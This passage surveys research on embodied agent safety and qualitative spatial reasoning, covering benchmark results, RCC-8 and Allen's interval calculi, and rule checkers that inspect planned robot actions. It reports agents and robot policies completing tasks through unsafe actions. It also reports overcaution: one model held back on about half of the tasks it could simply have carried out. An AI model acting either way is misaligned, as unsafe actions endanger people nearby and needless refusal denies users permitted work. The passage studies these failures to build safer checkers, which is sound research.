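A later experiment on the same test had a different result. In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B a graph of the scene. A larger Qwen model had recorded relations such as "inside" and "next to" in the graph and marked which objects were flammable.

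| Qwen3-VL-8B | Safe success | "Before" conditions met | "After" conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 18.4% | 17.2% | 46.2% |
| Describes objects and relations first | 20.0% | 17.2% | 42.8% |
| Receives the graph | 28.0% | 19.2% | 57.5% |
| Graph, rules and advice | 48.7% | 46.8% | 89.4% |

The graph alone made almost no difference to the "before" conditions. The full system adds rules that compare the graph with the agent's intended next action. For instance, one rule applies when something flammable is next to a heat source. When a rule applies, the agent gets advice on what to do and when. Because the rules can respond only to what is in the graph, the graph must already have contained many of the relevant relations when it was used alone. The small model was given those relations but failed to infer what they meant for its next action.

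*Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit from relations, using GPT-4o and a single camera on the robot. The system also keeps a graph with relations such as "on", "in" and "near". Gemini 2.5 Flash proposes the relations, and the system corrects them with depth measurements because the model's judgements are unreliable. Before each action, a second copy of GPT-4o checks the proposed action against the graph and triggers replanning if it finds a danger.

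With this graph, the agent completed 59% of the tasks safely. That fell to 17% when the checker received only a list of the objects seen so far, 21% when it had no memory, and 13% when it received every earlier image. These scores come from only about 17 tasks, but the gap between the graph and the bare list is large.

The two studies used different models and also used the graph differently. Sima and colleagues put it in the planner's prompt and left the planner to use it, whereas Li and colleagues had a separate checker compare each action against it. Relations seem to help most when the system has to check the next action against them. The checker was not enough on its own, because without the graph it had little information to work from.

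Using five cameras instead of one raised the ordinary GPT-4o planner's safe success from 0% to 21%, still far below the 59% that the graph system achieved with a single camera.

Memory matters because the robot's own work can hide a hazard. In one run, the agent put a saucepan on the stove, which blocked its view of a paper towel. The graph still recorded the towel near the stove, so the agent moved the towel before turning on the heat. The agent ignored a fifth of the warnings at random to prevent endless replanning. Making it act on every warning cut the remaining violations from 6 in 17 to 3 in 17.

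Training may offer another way to connect a relation to the action it makes dangerous. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *SafeBranch* that only a few steps in a run decide whether it is safe. They return the simulator to the step that caused a violation and ask the agent for a safe alternative. This gives a pair of examples that differ only in that step. In the tray case, the agent would move the tray with the cup still on it in one example and take the cup off first in the other.

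### More capable agents

Newer models complete more tasks, but they aren't reliably safer than older ones. Sima and colleagues ran two newer models on IS-Bench in 2026, without extra safety reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 88.0% of the tasks but only 25.8% safely, and GPT-5.2 completed 78.0% but only 28.0% safely. Both met about a fifth of the "before" conditions, about the same as the 2025 models. The 2025 and 2026 results seem comparable, because GPT-4o's safe success rate was nearly the same in both (33.8% and 35.3%).

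The pattern also appears in robot policies that output movements directly. *SafeManip* (2026) tested seven of them and counted how often each broke a safety condition in situations where it could. The most capable policies were often the least safe, and some reached their goal through an unsafe action.

The closest evidence for the newest models comes from *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tests what they propose to do. It showed sixteen models AI-generated scenes with an instruction for a robot. The model had to choose a type of response, such as proceeding, refusing or proceeding with precautions, then explain the risk and give the next action. The hazards include liquids near electrical equipment and blades pointing at people, as well as some that aren't spatial.

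Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the 1,092 single images. It chose the right type of response for 72.6% of them. It also identified the risk in 69.6%, and did both and gave a workable way of handling the risk in 56.1%. When it chose the right type of response, it nearly always identified the risk, but it was less reliable at working out how to handle it. GPT-6 Astra had the same weakness in tasks shown as a sequence of images. When the right response was to proceed with precautions, and the model recognised both this and the risk, it still failed to handle the risk properly in 27.1% of cases.

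Both models also leaned towards caution. On the single images, Claude Opus 5.5 approved only 4.6% of the tasks that called for a precaution, a question or a refusal, but it held back on 49.2% of the tasks it could simply have carried out. The agents in IS-Bench more often went ahead when they shouldn't have. This may be because asking a model to choose between proceeding and refusing makes it clear that safety is at issue, while telling an agent to pour the tea does not.

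## What is a qualitative spatial calculus, and how does it check a rule?

In one experiment, a household agent became much safer when a separate checker compared each planned action with a graph of relations such as "on", "in" and "near". Such a checker can use only the relations in its graph. Suppose the graph records that a knife is in a drawer and that the drawer is away from a child's play area. The graph doesn't record that the knife is away from the play area, but this follows from the two recorded relations, so the checker shouldn't need another picture to work it out.

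A qualitative spatial calculus makes such inferences mechanical. It is a finite set of spatial relations with rules for inferring new relations from known ones, without measurements. Some early researchers proposed a "poverty conjecture", which held that reasoning about space needs numbers (Cohn and Renz, 2008, *Qualitative Spatial Representation and Reasoning*). Later calculi have weakened the conjecture, although Cohn and Renz still regard qualitative and numerical methods as complementary.

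### The parts of a calculus

Every calculus starts from a set of *base relations*, of which exactly one holds between any two objects. "Near", "touching" and "inside" can't be the base relations, because a knife lying on the bottom of a drawer is both inside the drawer and touching it, and a knife in the house next door is not near it, touching it or inside it. If a robot can't tell which base relation holds, it keeps a set of candidates, such as {apart, touching}, or all of them if it knows nothing.

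The *converse* of a relation is the same relation read from the other end. For example, "right of" is the converse of "left of".

*Composition* takes the relation between x and y and the relation between y and z, and gives the possible relations between x and z. A composition table lists the result for every pair of base relations. Two relations are *conceptual neighbours* if one can follow the other directly as objects move or deform continuously.

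### The eight relations of RCC-8

RCC-8 is probably the best-known spatial calculus. It belongs to the Region Connection Calculus. *A Spatial Logic based on Regions and Connection* (Randell, Cui and Cohn, 1992) builds that calculus on a single relation, *connects with*. Region x connects with region y if they share at least one point, including points on their boundaries.

The other relations follow by definition. Region x is *part of* y if every region that connects with x also connects with y. Two regions *overlap* if some region is part of both. These definitions are enough to separate eight cases:

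| Relation of x to y | Definition | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| DC, disconnected | They do not connect | The heater and the table |
| EC, externally connected | They connect but do not overlap | The tray and the table under it |
| PO, partially overlapping | They overlap, but neither is part of the other | A play area and the area that a door sweeps as it opens |
| EQ, equal | Each is part of the other | The water in a full, sealed bottle and the bottle's hollow |
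| TPP, tangential proper part | x is part of y, they are not equal, and some third region touches both from outside | A hob built into the top of a kitchen unit, and the whole unit |
| NTPP, non-tangential proper part | x is part of y, and no third region touches both from outside | A knife in a closed drawer, and the drawer |
| TPPi | Converse of TPP | The unit and its hob |
| NTPPi | Converse of NTPP | The drawer and the knife |

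The knife is part of the drawer only if the drawer's region includes the space inside it. If the region were just the wood, the knife would only be touching it. Two separate solid objects can only be disconnected or touching, so the other six relations are used for hollows, zones and components.

Some evidence suggests that people draw the same distinctions. In *Spatial Reasoning with Topological Information*, Renz and Nebel report an experiment in which 20 students sorted 96 pictures of a red and a blue circle into groups of their own choosing. Their groupings largely followed the eight relations, and more than 95% of their descriptions used topological terms. However, the pictures were much simpler than a kitchen scene.

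### Three compositions

The knife is strictly inside the drawer (NTPP), and the drawer is disconnected from the play area (DC). If the knife and the play area shared a point, that point would also belong to the drawer, and the drawer would then connect with the play area. Since it doesn't, the knife must be disconnected from the play area, so NTPP followed by DC gives DC.

Suppose a hob is a tangential part of a kitchen unit (TPP), and a curtain touches the unit from outside (EC). The hob can't overlap the curtain, because the unit would then overlap it too. But the curtain may touch the unit at the hob or somewhere else, so TPP followed by EC gives {DC, EC}, meaning the hob and curtain are either disconnected or touching. Rule (d) keeps flammable things away from heat, so an agent has reason to look again and check whether the curtain touches the hob.

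The laptop's region is disconnected from the heater's, and the heater's region is disconnected from the cup's. Given only these two facts, any of the eight relations could hold between the laptop's region and the cup's.

Part of the composition table looks like this, with the relation of x to y on the left and that of y to z along the top:

| | DC | EC | TPP | NTPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC | All eight | All except EQ, TPPi, NTPPi | All except EQ, TPPi, NTPPi | All except EQ, TPPi, NTPPi |
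| EC | All except EQ, TPP, NTPP | All except NTPP, NTPPi | EC, PO, TPP, NTPP | PO, TPP, NTPP |
| TPP | DC | DC, EC | TPP, NTPP | NTPP |
| NTPP | DC | DC | NTPP | NTPP |

The full table has 64 entries. Leaving out the trivial ones that involve EQ gives 49, of which 12 give a single relation and three rule out nothing. A program can look up these answers, but none of the 32 language models tested in Cohn and Blackwell's *QSTRBench* (2026) consistently answered every question correctly.

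People tend to settle on one possibility when several remain. *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 20 German and 20 Mongolian speakers chose the relation they thought most likely to follow from two others. Both groups preferred "disconnected" whenever it was possible. If a rule requires two things to stay apart, that choice optimistically assumes that they do, whereas a calculus keeps the other possible relations open.

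Each entry in the table lists every relation that could hold, so any relation it leaves out is impossible, but one it includes may not be possible for the particular regions concerned. Cohn and Renz call this *weak composition*. For example, the table includes EC among the results of EC followed by EC, because some pairs of touching regions can both touch a third. In two dimensions, however, a doughnut touches the disc that fills its hole, and no third region can touch both without overlapping at least one of them.

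### From relations to a network

A real scene has many objects. A *constraint network* has a node for each region and a link for each pair, labelled with the set of relations still possible between them. *Path consistency* is a procedure that shrinks these sets by going through the objects three at a time:

Mᵢⱼ ← Mᵢⱼ ∩ (Mᵢₖ ∘ Mₖⱼ)

Here Mᵢⱼ is the set of relations still possible between regions i and j, ∘ is composition, and ∩ keeps only the relations that appear in both sets. Whenever Mᵢⱼ shrinks, the procedure rechecks the triples of regions that contain both i and j. It stops when no set changes any further or a set becomes empty.

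Take rule (c), which keeps chemicals in a closed container and apart from food. Bleach is strictly inside a bottle, the bottle is strictly inside a cupboard, and bread is strictly inside a bread bin. The robot can see that the cupboard and the bin don't overlap, but not whether they touch, so it records {DC, EC} for them. The procedure then finds:

| Pair | Inferred from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach and cupboard | Bleach NTPP bottle, bottle NTPP cupboard | NTPP |
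| Bleach and bin | Bleach NTPP cupboard, cupboard {DC, EC} bin | DC |
| Bleach and bread | Bleach DC bin, bin NTPPi bread | DC |

The remaining three pairs work out the same way. The robot started with four relations and now has a definite answer for the other six, including the one that rule (c) is about. These ten relations don't determine whether the cupboard touches the bin, but rule (c) doesn't depend on that.

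The same procedure can catch mistakes. Suppose a VLM classifies the bleach as touching the bread in another picture. The network already has {DC} for this pair and the new judgement adds {EC}. The two sets have no relation in common, so at least one of the five judgements must be wrong. The calculus can't identify which one, but the robot has a reason to look again before it acts. The procedure can't detect mistakes if all the judgements are consistent with each other.

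### How much the reasoning costs

Path consistency is quick to check. The work grows with the cube of the number of regions, so doubling the regions multiplies it by about eight. But *Efficient Methods for Qualitative Spatial Reasoning* (Renz and Nebel, 2011) gives an example of a network that passes even though no arrangement of regions could satisfy it. Deciding whether a network can be satisfied is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method is fast for every large network.

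Particular kinds of uncertainty make the problem hard. The eight base relations can form 256 sets, and 76 of these make the problem NP-complete when a network can use them alongside the base relations. One of the 76 means that one region is strictly inside the other, whether or not it touches the other's boundary, but which region is inside is unknown. Renz and Nebel list three large collections of sets, with 148, 158 and 160 members, for which path consistency always gives the right answer. Renz (1999), in *Maximal Tractable Fragments of the Region Connection Calculus*, proved that these are the only collections that contain all the base relations and can't be enlarged without losing the guarantee that the problem can be solved quickly.

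Safety checks can mostly stay within these collections. All three include "apart or touching", "somewhere inside" and "anything except disconnected", the last of which would violate the separation part of rule (c). A checker can therefore add the violation to the network and run the procedure. If a set becomes empty, the violation is impossible and the rule must hold.

For networks outside the collections, a program has to split the uncertain sets into smaller ones and try the combinations. This is much faster if it splits them into sets from the 148-member collection instead of into single relations. Renz and Nebel calculate that, at 100,000 checks a second, the worst case for seven regions would take 20 milliseconds with sets from the collection and 500 days with single relations. In practice, their program solved almost all of its test networks with up to 100 regions in less than a second.

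They also show that one-piece regions in three-dimensional space can realise any consistent network. This isn't true on a flat map, where five such regions can't all touch one another. The regions may need very strange shapes, though, so real cupboards and bottles may not be able to satisfy a consistent description of a kitchen.

### Allen's intervals and the block algebra

RCC-8 can't express rule (a), which forbids carrying liquid above electronics. Whether a cup is held over a laptop or beside it, the relation in RCC-8 is "disconnected". Telling these cases apart requires a calculus with directional relations, such as "above".

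James Allen's interval algebra, published in 1983, was originally about time. It has 13 base relations between two intervals, such as a meeting and a lunch break, and they depend only on the order of the endpoints. If x runs from x⁻ to x⁺ and y runs from y⁻ to y⁺, they are:

| Relation of x to y | Endpoints | Converse |
|---|---|---|
| before | x⁺ < y⁻ | after |
| meets | x⁺ = y⁻ | met by |
| overlaps | x⁻ < y⁻ < x⁺ < y⁺ | overlapped by |
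| starts | x⁻ = y⁻ and x⁺ < y⁺ | started by |
| during | y⁻ < x⁻ and x⁺ < y⁺ | contains |
| finishes | y⁻ < x⁻ and x⁺ = y⁺ | finished by |
| equals | x⁻ = y⁻ and x⁺ = y⁺ | equals |

The *block algebra* applies these relations to space. It puts a box around each object, with sides parallel to the axes, and records one Allen relation per axis for each pair of boxes. That gives 13² = 169 base relations in two dimensions and 13³ = 2,197 in three. Researchers call the two-dimensional version the rectangle algebra. *Acquiring Qualitative Explainable Graphs for Automated Driving Scene Interpretation* (2023) uses it to describe relations between the boxes around vehicles.

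Composition works one axis at a time. In the kitchen from the first section, the cup's left-to-right extent is during the tray's, and the tray's extent is after the laptop's, so the cup's extent must also be after the laptop's. The robot can conclude this without measuring the cup.

Reasoning with uncertain relations is again hard in general. In *Reasoning about temporal relations*, Krokhin, Jeavons and Jonsson (2001) proved that Allen's algebra has exactly eighteen maximal tractable fragments. A robot that already has a box for each object can avoid this problem because it only has to compare the boxes' endpoints.

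### Checking rule (a)

The cup is above the laptop if their extents overlap on both horizontal axes and the cup is higher. "Overlap" here has its ordinary meaning, which covers nine of Allen's relations, all except before, after, meets and met by. If S stands for those nine, then

Above(c, e) holds when the x-relation is in S, the y-relation is in S, and the z-relation is after or met by

where each relation is that of c to e. Rule (a) then forbids Above(c, e) whenever c holds liquid and e is electronic. Those two conditions are facts about the objects, which the robot has to get from somewhere else.

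This definition covers 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 of the 2,197 relations. *A graph-based spatial temporal logic for knowledge representation and automated reasoning* (2020) has a much narrower definition for a block "completely on top of" another, which requires their extents to be equal on both horizontal axes and to meet on the vertical axis. A cup on a laptop does not satisfy it because the cup is smaller.

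At the start, the cup's relation to the laptop is *after* on the x-axis, *during* on the y-axis and *met by* on the z-axis. The z-relation is *met by* because the tray and the laptop happen to be equally thick, so the bottom of the cup is level with the top of the laptop. The x-relation isn't in S, so the rule isn't broken.

Now the robot lifts the cup by 10 cm and carries it straight to the left end of the table. The y-relation remains during, and the z-relation becomes after. Only the x-relation changes on the way. The laptop extends from 0.20 to 0.55 m, and the cup is 0.08 m wide:

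| Centre of cup (m) | Extent of cup (m) | x-relation to laptop | Rule (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1.06–1.14 | after | Kept |
| 0.59 | 0.55–0.63 | met by | Kept |
| 0.57 | 0.53–0.61 | overlapped by | Broken |
| 0.51 | 0.47–0.55 | finishes | Broken |
| 0.40 | 0.36–0.44 | during | Broken |
| 0.24 | 0.20–0.28 | starts | Broken |
| 0.18 | 0.14–0.22 | overlaps | Broken |
| 0.16 | 0.12–0.20 | meets | Kept |
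| 0.10 | 0.06–0.14 | before | Kept |

If the robot first moves the cup forward to y = 0.15, the cup extends from 0.11 to 0.19 m on that axis, and the laptop from 0.25 to 0.50 m. The y-relation is now "before", so the cup can pass the laptop without breaking the rule. The detour behind the laptop also satisfies the rule, because the y-relation is then "after". That route brings the cup closer to the person, but this encoding does not measure distance.

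### Where the boxes mislead

Cohn and Renz warn that projecting objects onto axes can mislead when the objects aren't aligned with them. If someone turned the laptop by 45 degrees, its box would be 0.42 m on each side, and the laptop would fill just under half of it. The check would then raise an alarm for a cup over bare table in a corner of the box. This is the safer kind of error for rule (a), but it would be more dangerous for rule (c), because a bottle standing outside an L-shaped cupboard, in the angle between its two arms, would count as inside it.

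The check can miss a violation on the vertical axis when the laptop is open, because the laptop's box then reaches to the top of the screen, perhaps 0.25 m above the table. A cup held low over the keyboard would be "during" the laptop's box on the z-axis, not "after" or "met by" it, so the check would pass. Giving the keyboard and the screen separate boxes solves this.

Measurement errors cause a similar problem with "met by", which requires two heights to be exactly equal. Suppose the cup is standing on the laptop and a depth camera puts its bottom 5 mm too low. The z-relation becomes "overlapped by", and the check misses the worst case. The program should therefore treat heights within, say, 1 cm of each other as equal. *PAA* (2026), which extends Allen's algebra with probabilities, makes the more general point that when positions are uncertain, contact has a positive probability only if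 the definition allows some tolerance.

### Order without timing

Each relation in the table of the cup's path is a conceptual neighbour of the next. The cup can't get from *after* to *before* without passing through relations in S, however fast it moves. This is useful when a monitor has only the states at the start and end of an action, as in SafeRelBench. If the cup was to the right of the laptop and is now to its left, it either passed over, under or through the laptop's position or went around it. A planner can be made to specify which, and a plan without a detour fails the check before the robot moves.

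RCC-8 gives a similar order for rule (f), about the area that cones mark off. A robot small enough to fit inside the area goes through DC, EC, PO, TPP and NTPP in turn as it drives in. EC is the last relation before it breaks the rule. If a camera-based monitor reports DC and then NTPP, it has missed the relations in between or made a mistake.

*Oriented Straight Line Segment Algebra* (Moratz, Lücke and Mossakowski, 2018) describes how a sequence of neighbouring relations can model an agent's movement. *Temporal Sequences of Qualitative Information* (Cohen-Solal, Bouzid and Niveau) gives a complete procedure for deciding whether a sequence of topological relations is possible for moving regions of constant size, which suits rigid robots and fixed zones.

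The sequence of relations does not give the timing. The cup is over the laptop for 0.43 m of its path, which takes 1.7 s at 0.25 m/s and 0.43 s at 1 m/s, but the sequence is the same at both speeds. DC also covers every distance from a millimetre upwards, so the robot from the first section, which needs a metre to stop from 2 m/s, would get no useful warning from the change to EC.

A designer can add a warning zone that extends a metre beyond the cones on every side. The closed area is then strictly inside the warning zone, and EC followed by NTPP gives {PO, TPP, NTPP}. A robot that touches the closed area must therefore already overlap the warning zone or be inside it. The calculus guarantees that the warning comes first, but the designer has to use measurements to set a margin that makes it early enough.

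### Calculi for direction

Other calculi describe direction in the horizontal plane, and they differ in their frame of reference. The cardinal direction calculus uses an absolute frame, and its nine relations are the eight compass directions and "same place". The STAR calculus can divide the compass more finely, using any number of lines through a point. Cohn and Renz note that with more than two lines, one can construct a coordinate system from the relations, so the calculus is no longer purely qualitative.

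Oriented-point calculi use an intrinsic frame. Each object is a point with a direction, such as a person facing a certain way. Moratz and colleagues study a related calculus that uses short arrows instead. A point can be to the left or right of an arrow or at one of five places along its line. This gives 7⁴ = 2,401 conceivable relations between two arrows, but only 72 are geometrically possible.

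In such a calculus, the designer must state whose left is meant. "The left end of the table" has one formal version for the person's arrow and another for the camera's, so a program can't confuse them, but it still has to determine which one the speaker meant. Reasoning also takes more computation here, because checking the consistency of relative positions is NP-hard.

### Robots that turned camera data into relations

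Some robots computed these relations from camera data well before VLMs. In *Robust Natural Language Processing*, Spranger, Suchan and Bhatt (2016) used Sony humanoid robots to track blocks moving across coloured regions on the floor. The robots' vision system processed 30 frames a second, combined them with readings from sensors in the body, and estimated each object's position and size. A reasoning program then turned these estimates into RCC-8 relations and used Allen's relations to order them in time. It recorded that a block "moves into" a region if the block was outside at one moment and inside at the next.

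One robot described in English what it had seen, and another, watching from a different place, judged whether the description was right. The researchers ran 10,000 such exchanges on about 200 recorded scenes. They point out that small errors in position often leave the relation unchanged, and that the program needs only one observation of each state. If it misses ten frames but sees the block once outside and once inside, it still reports the movement correctly.

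That works when the block is well inside or well outside the region. Near the edge, an error of a few millimetres can change the relation, and many safety rules are about edges. The robots also ran the same software, so their agreement is limited evidence that the relations were correct.

*Grounding Dynamic Spatial Relations for Embodied (Robot) Interaction*, a companion paper by Spranger, Suchan and colleagues (2016), shows how much depends on the designers' choices. They obtained their relations by applying thresholds to measured positions, sizes and angles. They left out "meets", "starts" and "finishes" as irrelevant to visual perception, because these relations last only an instant. That is reasonable for a block sliding across the floor, but a robot that has to follow rule (a) needs "meets", because a cup standing on a laptop meets it for as long as it stands there.

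## Do language models reason correctly in these calculi?

A rule checker first has to recognise a relation, such as a curtain touching a kitchen unit. It then has to infer how the curtain is related to the hob built into the unit. A program can do the second step with a lookup table, but a vision-language agent without one has to do both steps itself. Researchers have tested the two abilities separately, and the best models are much more reliable at inferring new relations from stated ones than at recognising relations in pictures.

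### Inferring relations from stated ones

In *An Evaluation of ChatGPT-4's Qualitative Spatial Reasoning Capabilities in RCC-8*, Cohn (2023) gave ChatGPT-4 the definitions of the eight relations and asked it for 49 compositions. It got 11 completely right. The first question was which relations can hold between x and z if x is disconnected from y and y is disconnected from z. All eight are possible, as with the laptop, heater and cup in the previous section, but ChatGPT-4 answered that x and z must be either disconnected or touching. Cohn and Robert Blackwell extended the test to six models in 2024.

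Cohn and Blackwell followed with a much larger test, QSTRBench, in May 2026. They gave 32 models 1,806 questions covering nine calculi for space and time. Of these, 1,602 are on composition, 102 on converses and 102 on conceptual neighbours. Each question comes with definitions of the relations, and an answer counts only if it lists exactly the correct relations. An RCC-8 composition question has 255 possible answers, so a guess is rarely correct.

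GPT-3.5 Turbo, from January 2024, scored 0.06, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 0.92 at high reasoning effort. The improvement depends on the model working through the problem before it answers. GPT-5 wrote an average of 4,149 tokens per question and scored 0.90, while the next version, GPT-5.1, wrote an average of 24 and scored only 0.22. The two smallest models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, did worst, which matters for robots that have to run a small model on board.

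The table gives the best result for each calculus. Ranges give the lowest and highest of three runs. All GPT-5.2 results are at high effort.

| Calculus | What it describes | Relations | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point algebra | Order of moments in time | 3 | 15 of 15 (about half the models) |
| RCC-5 | Regions, ignoring whether boundaries touch | 5 | 35 of 35 (o3) |
| Cardinal directions | Compass directions | 9 | 99 of 99 (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
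| STAR | Directions in numbered sectors | 9 | 99 of 99 (GPT-5.2) |
| Allen's algebra | Intervals | 13 | 192–193 of 195 (GPT-5.2) |
| INDU | Intervals and which is longer | 25 | 660–664 of 675 (GPT-5.2) |
| Nine-intersection model | Much the same eight cases as RCC-8, defined differently | 8 | 75–77 of 80 (GPT-5.2) |
| RCC-8 | Regions | 8 | 74–77 of 80 (GPT-5) |
| RCC-22 | Regions and their hollows | 22 | 415 of 528 (Grok 4) |

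RCC-22 accounts for most of GPT-5.2's errors. Without it, the model's score would be 98%.

GPT-5's result on RCC-8 also hides a large difference between types of question. It made 14 mistakes in three runs, and 13 of them were about conceptual neighbours. It therefore got 191 of 192 compositions right but only 11 of 24 questions about neighbours. (Cohn and Blackwell describe the one wrong composition as a missing relation, but the relation they name is not possible in that case, so they may have misreported the example.)

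### Where hollows matter

RCC-22 is harder because it takes objects' shapes into account. It splits "disconnected" and "touching" into finer relations, according to whether each region lies inside, partly inside or outside the other's convex hull. If a mug's region is just the china, RCC-8 gives the same relation for a spoon leaning inside the mug and a spoon leaning against the outside. RCC-22 distinguishes them, which would be useful for checking whether something is in an open container.

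GPT-5.2 answered 407 to 415 of the 528 questions correctly in each run, but only 67% of them correctly in all three. It got some compositions wrong every time. For example, when a laptop is beside a mug, with neither in the other's hull, and a spoon stands in the mug, GPT-5.2 never correctly listed the possible relations between the laptop and the spoon. It and Grok 4 most often left out relations that RCC-8 doesn't have.

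The number of relations can't be the whole explanation, because INDU has 25 and GPT-5.2 got 98% of the INDU questions right. RCC-22 is less widely documented, and nobody had published its conceptual neighbours before this test, so the models had probably seen less about it in training.

### Memory or reasoning?

A model could do well on RCC-8 by remembering the published composition table. Cohn and Blackwell checked for this in OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) by renaming the relations. First they replaced the usual names with invented words, such as "asharge" for disconnected and "delizzy" for strictly inside, which made little difference to accuracy. In another test they swapped the usual names, so that PO, which normally means partial overlap, meant disconnected, and o1 still scored 0.80. A model that ignored the definitions and relied on the names would have done far worse.

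o1 also scored 0.81 with the usual names and no definitions at all. It could evidently draw on its training when it had to, and follow the prompt when the two conflicted. The wording of the definitions was still close to that in published papers, so the test doesn't fully separate reasoning from memory.

o1's accuracy fell to 0.53 when small text drawings replaced the definitions and invented words replaced the names. Partial overlap, for example, was drawn as XXBBYY, where B marks the part that x and y share. Cohn and Blackwell take this to suggest that o1 relied on its training and had trouble interpreting diagrams.

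The drawings may also have misled the model, because they show line segments instead of areas. If two segments both touch a third from outside, they are either on opposite sides of it, and so disconnected, or on the same side, where they are equal or one contains the other. Two areas that touch a third from outside can also touch each other or partly overlap, and the correct answer includes these possibilities. A model that took the drawings literally would therefore lose marks even if its reasoning was sound.

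### Omitted and added relations

For a safety check, the kind of mistake matters as well as the number of mistakes. In the kitchen unit example, the hob and the curtain are either disconnected (DC) or touching (EC), so the correct answer is {DC, EC}. If a model answers {DC}, it omits a possible relation, and a checker relying on that answer will treat the curtain as clear of the hob. If it answers {DC, EC, PO}, it adds an impossible relation. The checker still can't rule out contact, so the robot looks again, just as it would after the correct answer.

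More generally, a checker should accept that a rule holds only if every relation still possible satisfies it. An added relation can waste time by turning "safe" into "don't know", while an omitted one can turn "don't know" into "safe". The omission can also cause further errors, because path consistency removes the omitted relation from the network and bases further conclusions on the relations that are left.

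Cohn and Blackwell counted the correct relations each model omitted and the wrong ones it added. The correct answers to all 1,602 composition questions contain 7,844 relations. The table gives both counts for one run, or the average per run for models with three runs.

| Model | Omitted | Share omitted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 138 | 1.8% | 245 |
| GPT-5.2, default effort | 152 | 1.9% | 493 |
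| GPT-5 | 185 | 2.4% | 239 |
| Grok 4 | 331 | 4.2% | 76 |
| o3 | 588 | 7.5% | 701 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 875 | 11.2% | 935 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3,169 | 40.4% | 1,545 |

Grok 4 made slightly fewer total mistakes than GPT-5 but omitted almost twice as many relations, so GPT-5 would be the safer choice for a checker. Omitting relations is the more dangerous error, and 28 of 33 models (counting GPT-5.2's two settings separately) omitted more relations than they added, while five of the best six did the opposite. These totals mainly reflect INDU and RCC-22, which supply 1,109 of the 1,602 questions. On RCC-8 alone, GPT-5.2 at high effort got only one composition wrong in three runs.

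A designer could ask the model the same question several times and keep every relation that appears in any answer. This would recover relations that the model sometimes but not always omits, but it would also keep more relations that the model wrongly adds.

Added relations aren't always harmless, though. In the previous section's example, a robot that touches the area closed off by cones must overlap the warning zone around that area or be inside it. If the camera system wrongly reports that the robot is disconnected from the warning zone, the report contradicts the correct composition, which exposes the error. But if a model has wrongly added "disconnected" to the composition, that relation remains as the only possibility and the camera system's error goes unnoticed.

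Mistakes about conceptual neighbours can have a similar effect, because every neighbour a model wrongly adds lets a monitor accept another impossible jump between relations. In 8 of its 13 wrong answers about RCC-8 neighbours, GPT-5 listed all the right relations and added wrong ones.

### Recognising a relation in a picture

These tests give the model the relation between x and y. A robot has to work it out from camera images, and VLMs have had difficulty even with simple drawings. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, 2024) tested four models on seven tasks that use basic geometric shapes and that people should get entirely right. The models averaged 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%.

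*RCC-8 as a Benchmark for Diagrammatic Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Blackwell and Cohn, 2026) tested newer models on diagrams of the eight relations and found that none was fully reliable. The models recognised relations between squares or circles more readily than between triangles or irregular blobs. The best models usually did better with vector diagrams, which store shapes as coordinates, than with raster diagrams, which store pixels. Even these models had problems when two shapes touched exactly.

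Two circles show why exact contact is difficult. Suppose the smaller has a radius of 30 pixels and the larger a radius of 40:

| Distance between centres (pixels) | Relation of smaller circle to larger |
|---|---|
| More than 70 | Disconnected (DC) |
| Exactly 70 | Touching from outside (EC) |
| Between 10 and 70 | Partly overlapping (PO) |
| Exactly 10 | Inside and touching the edge (TPP) |
| Less than 10 | Strictly inside (NTPP) |

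The two touching relations each hold at a single distance, while the other three each hold over a range. Moving one circle by a pixel turns "touching" into "disconnected" or "partly overlapping", and a pixel is much smaller than the patches a VLM's encoder divides the picture into.

A vector file gives the centres and radii as text, so a model can answer the same question by calculating the distance and comparing it with 70. This probably explains much of the advantage of vector diagrams, and may also explain why circles and squares were easier than blobs, which need far more calculation. If so, we can learn little from the vector results about how well the models see pixel images, such as those from a robot's camera.

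*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) also suggests that models read symbols better than shapes. It gave three models images of 15-by-15 grids, drawn with either text characters or black squares, and asked them to copy out which cells were filled. With squares, the models' F1 scores were 29% to 39%, which was 34 to 54 points lower than with characters. They labelled 60% to 73% of the cells correctly, but calling every cell empty would have scored 58% to 89%, depending on the grid.

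Vector files don't help with every task. *SVG Decomposition for Enhancing Large Multimodal Models Visualization Comprehension* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 11B on finding routes through floor plans. In most cases the models did worse with the vector file alone than with an ordinary picture, and providing both the file and the picture recovered only part of the loss. These are older models, and a floor plan contains many more coordinates than a diagram of two circles.

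For rule (d), which keeps flammable things away from heat, the distinction between "disconnected" (DC) and "touching" (EC) can be critical. A model that reports a gap between a towel and a heater that are touching has missed the hazard. Mistaking contact for overlap is easier to correct, because two solid objects can't overlap. A checker can also record {DC, EC} whenever two objects are very close, so that it doesn't rely on the model detecting exact contact.

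Whether objects touch matters less for containment. In the bleach example from the previous section, the robot records that the bottle is strictly inside the cupboard. If it instead recorded that the bottle was inside and touching the cupboard's edge, the calculus would still show that the bleach and the bread are apart.

### Leaving the inference to a solver

A model's mistakes in composition need not matter if a program can do the inference. Cohn and Blackwell point out that two existing reasoning programs, GQR and SparQ, would answer every QSTRBench question correctly if given a correct translation into their notation. A program would also be faster and cheaper. GPT-5.2 at high effort cost about 4 cents a question and DeepSeek R1 typically took 226 seconds, while a program can look up an RCC-8 composition almost instantly. But a program can't handle different ways of saying the same thing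 in ordinary language, so the language model would still have to translate.

StepGame, a set of text puzzles from 2022, tests this division of labour. Each puzzle describes where several objects are relative to one another and asks about two of them. For example, a lamp is left of a clock, the clock is above a sink, and the sink is right of a door. If each statement means one step on a grid, a solver can add the steps:

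(−1, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1)

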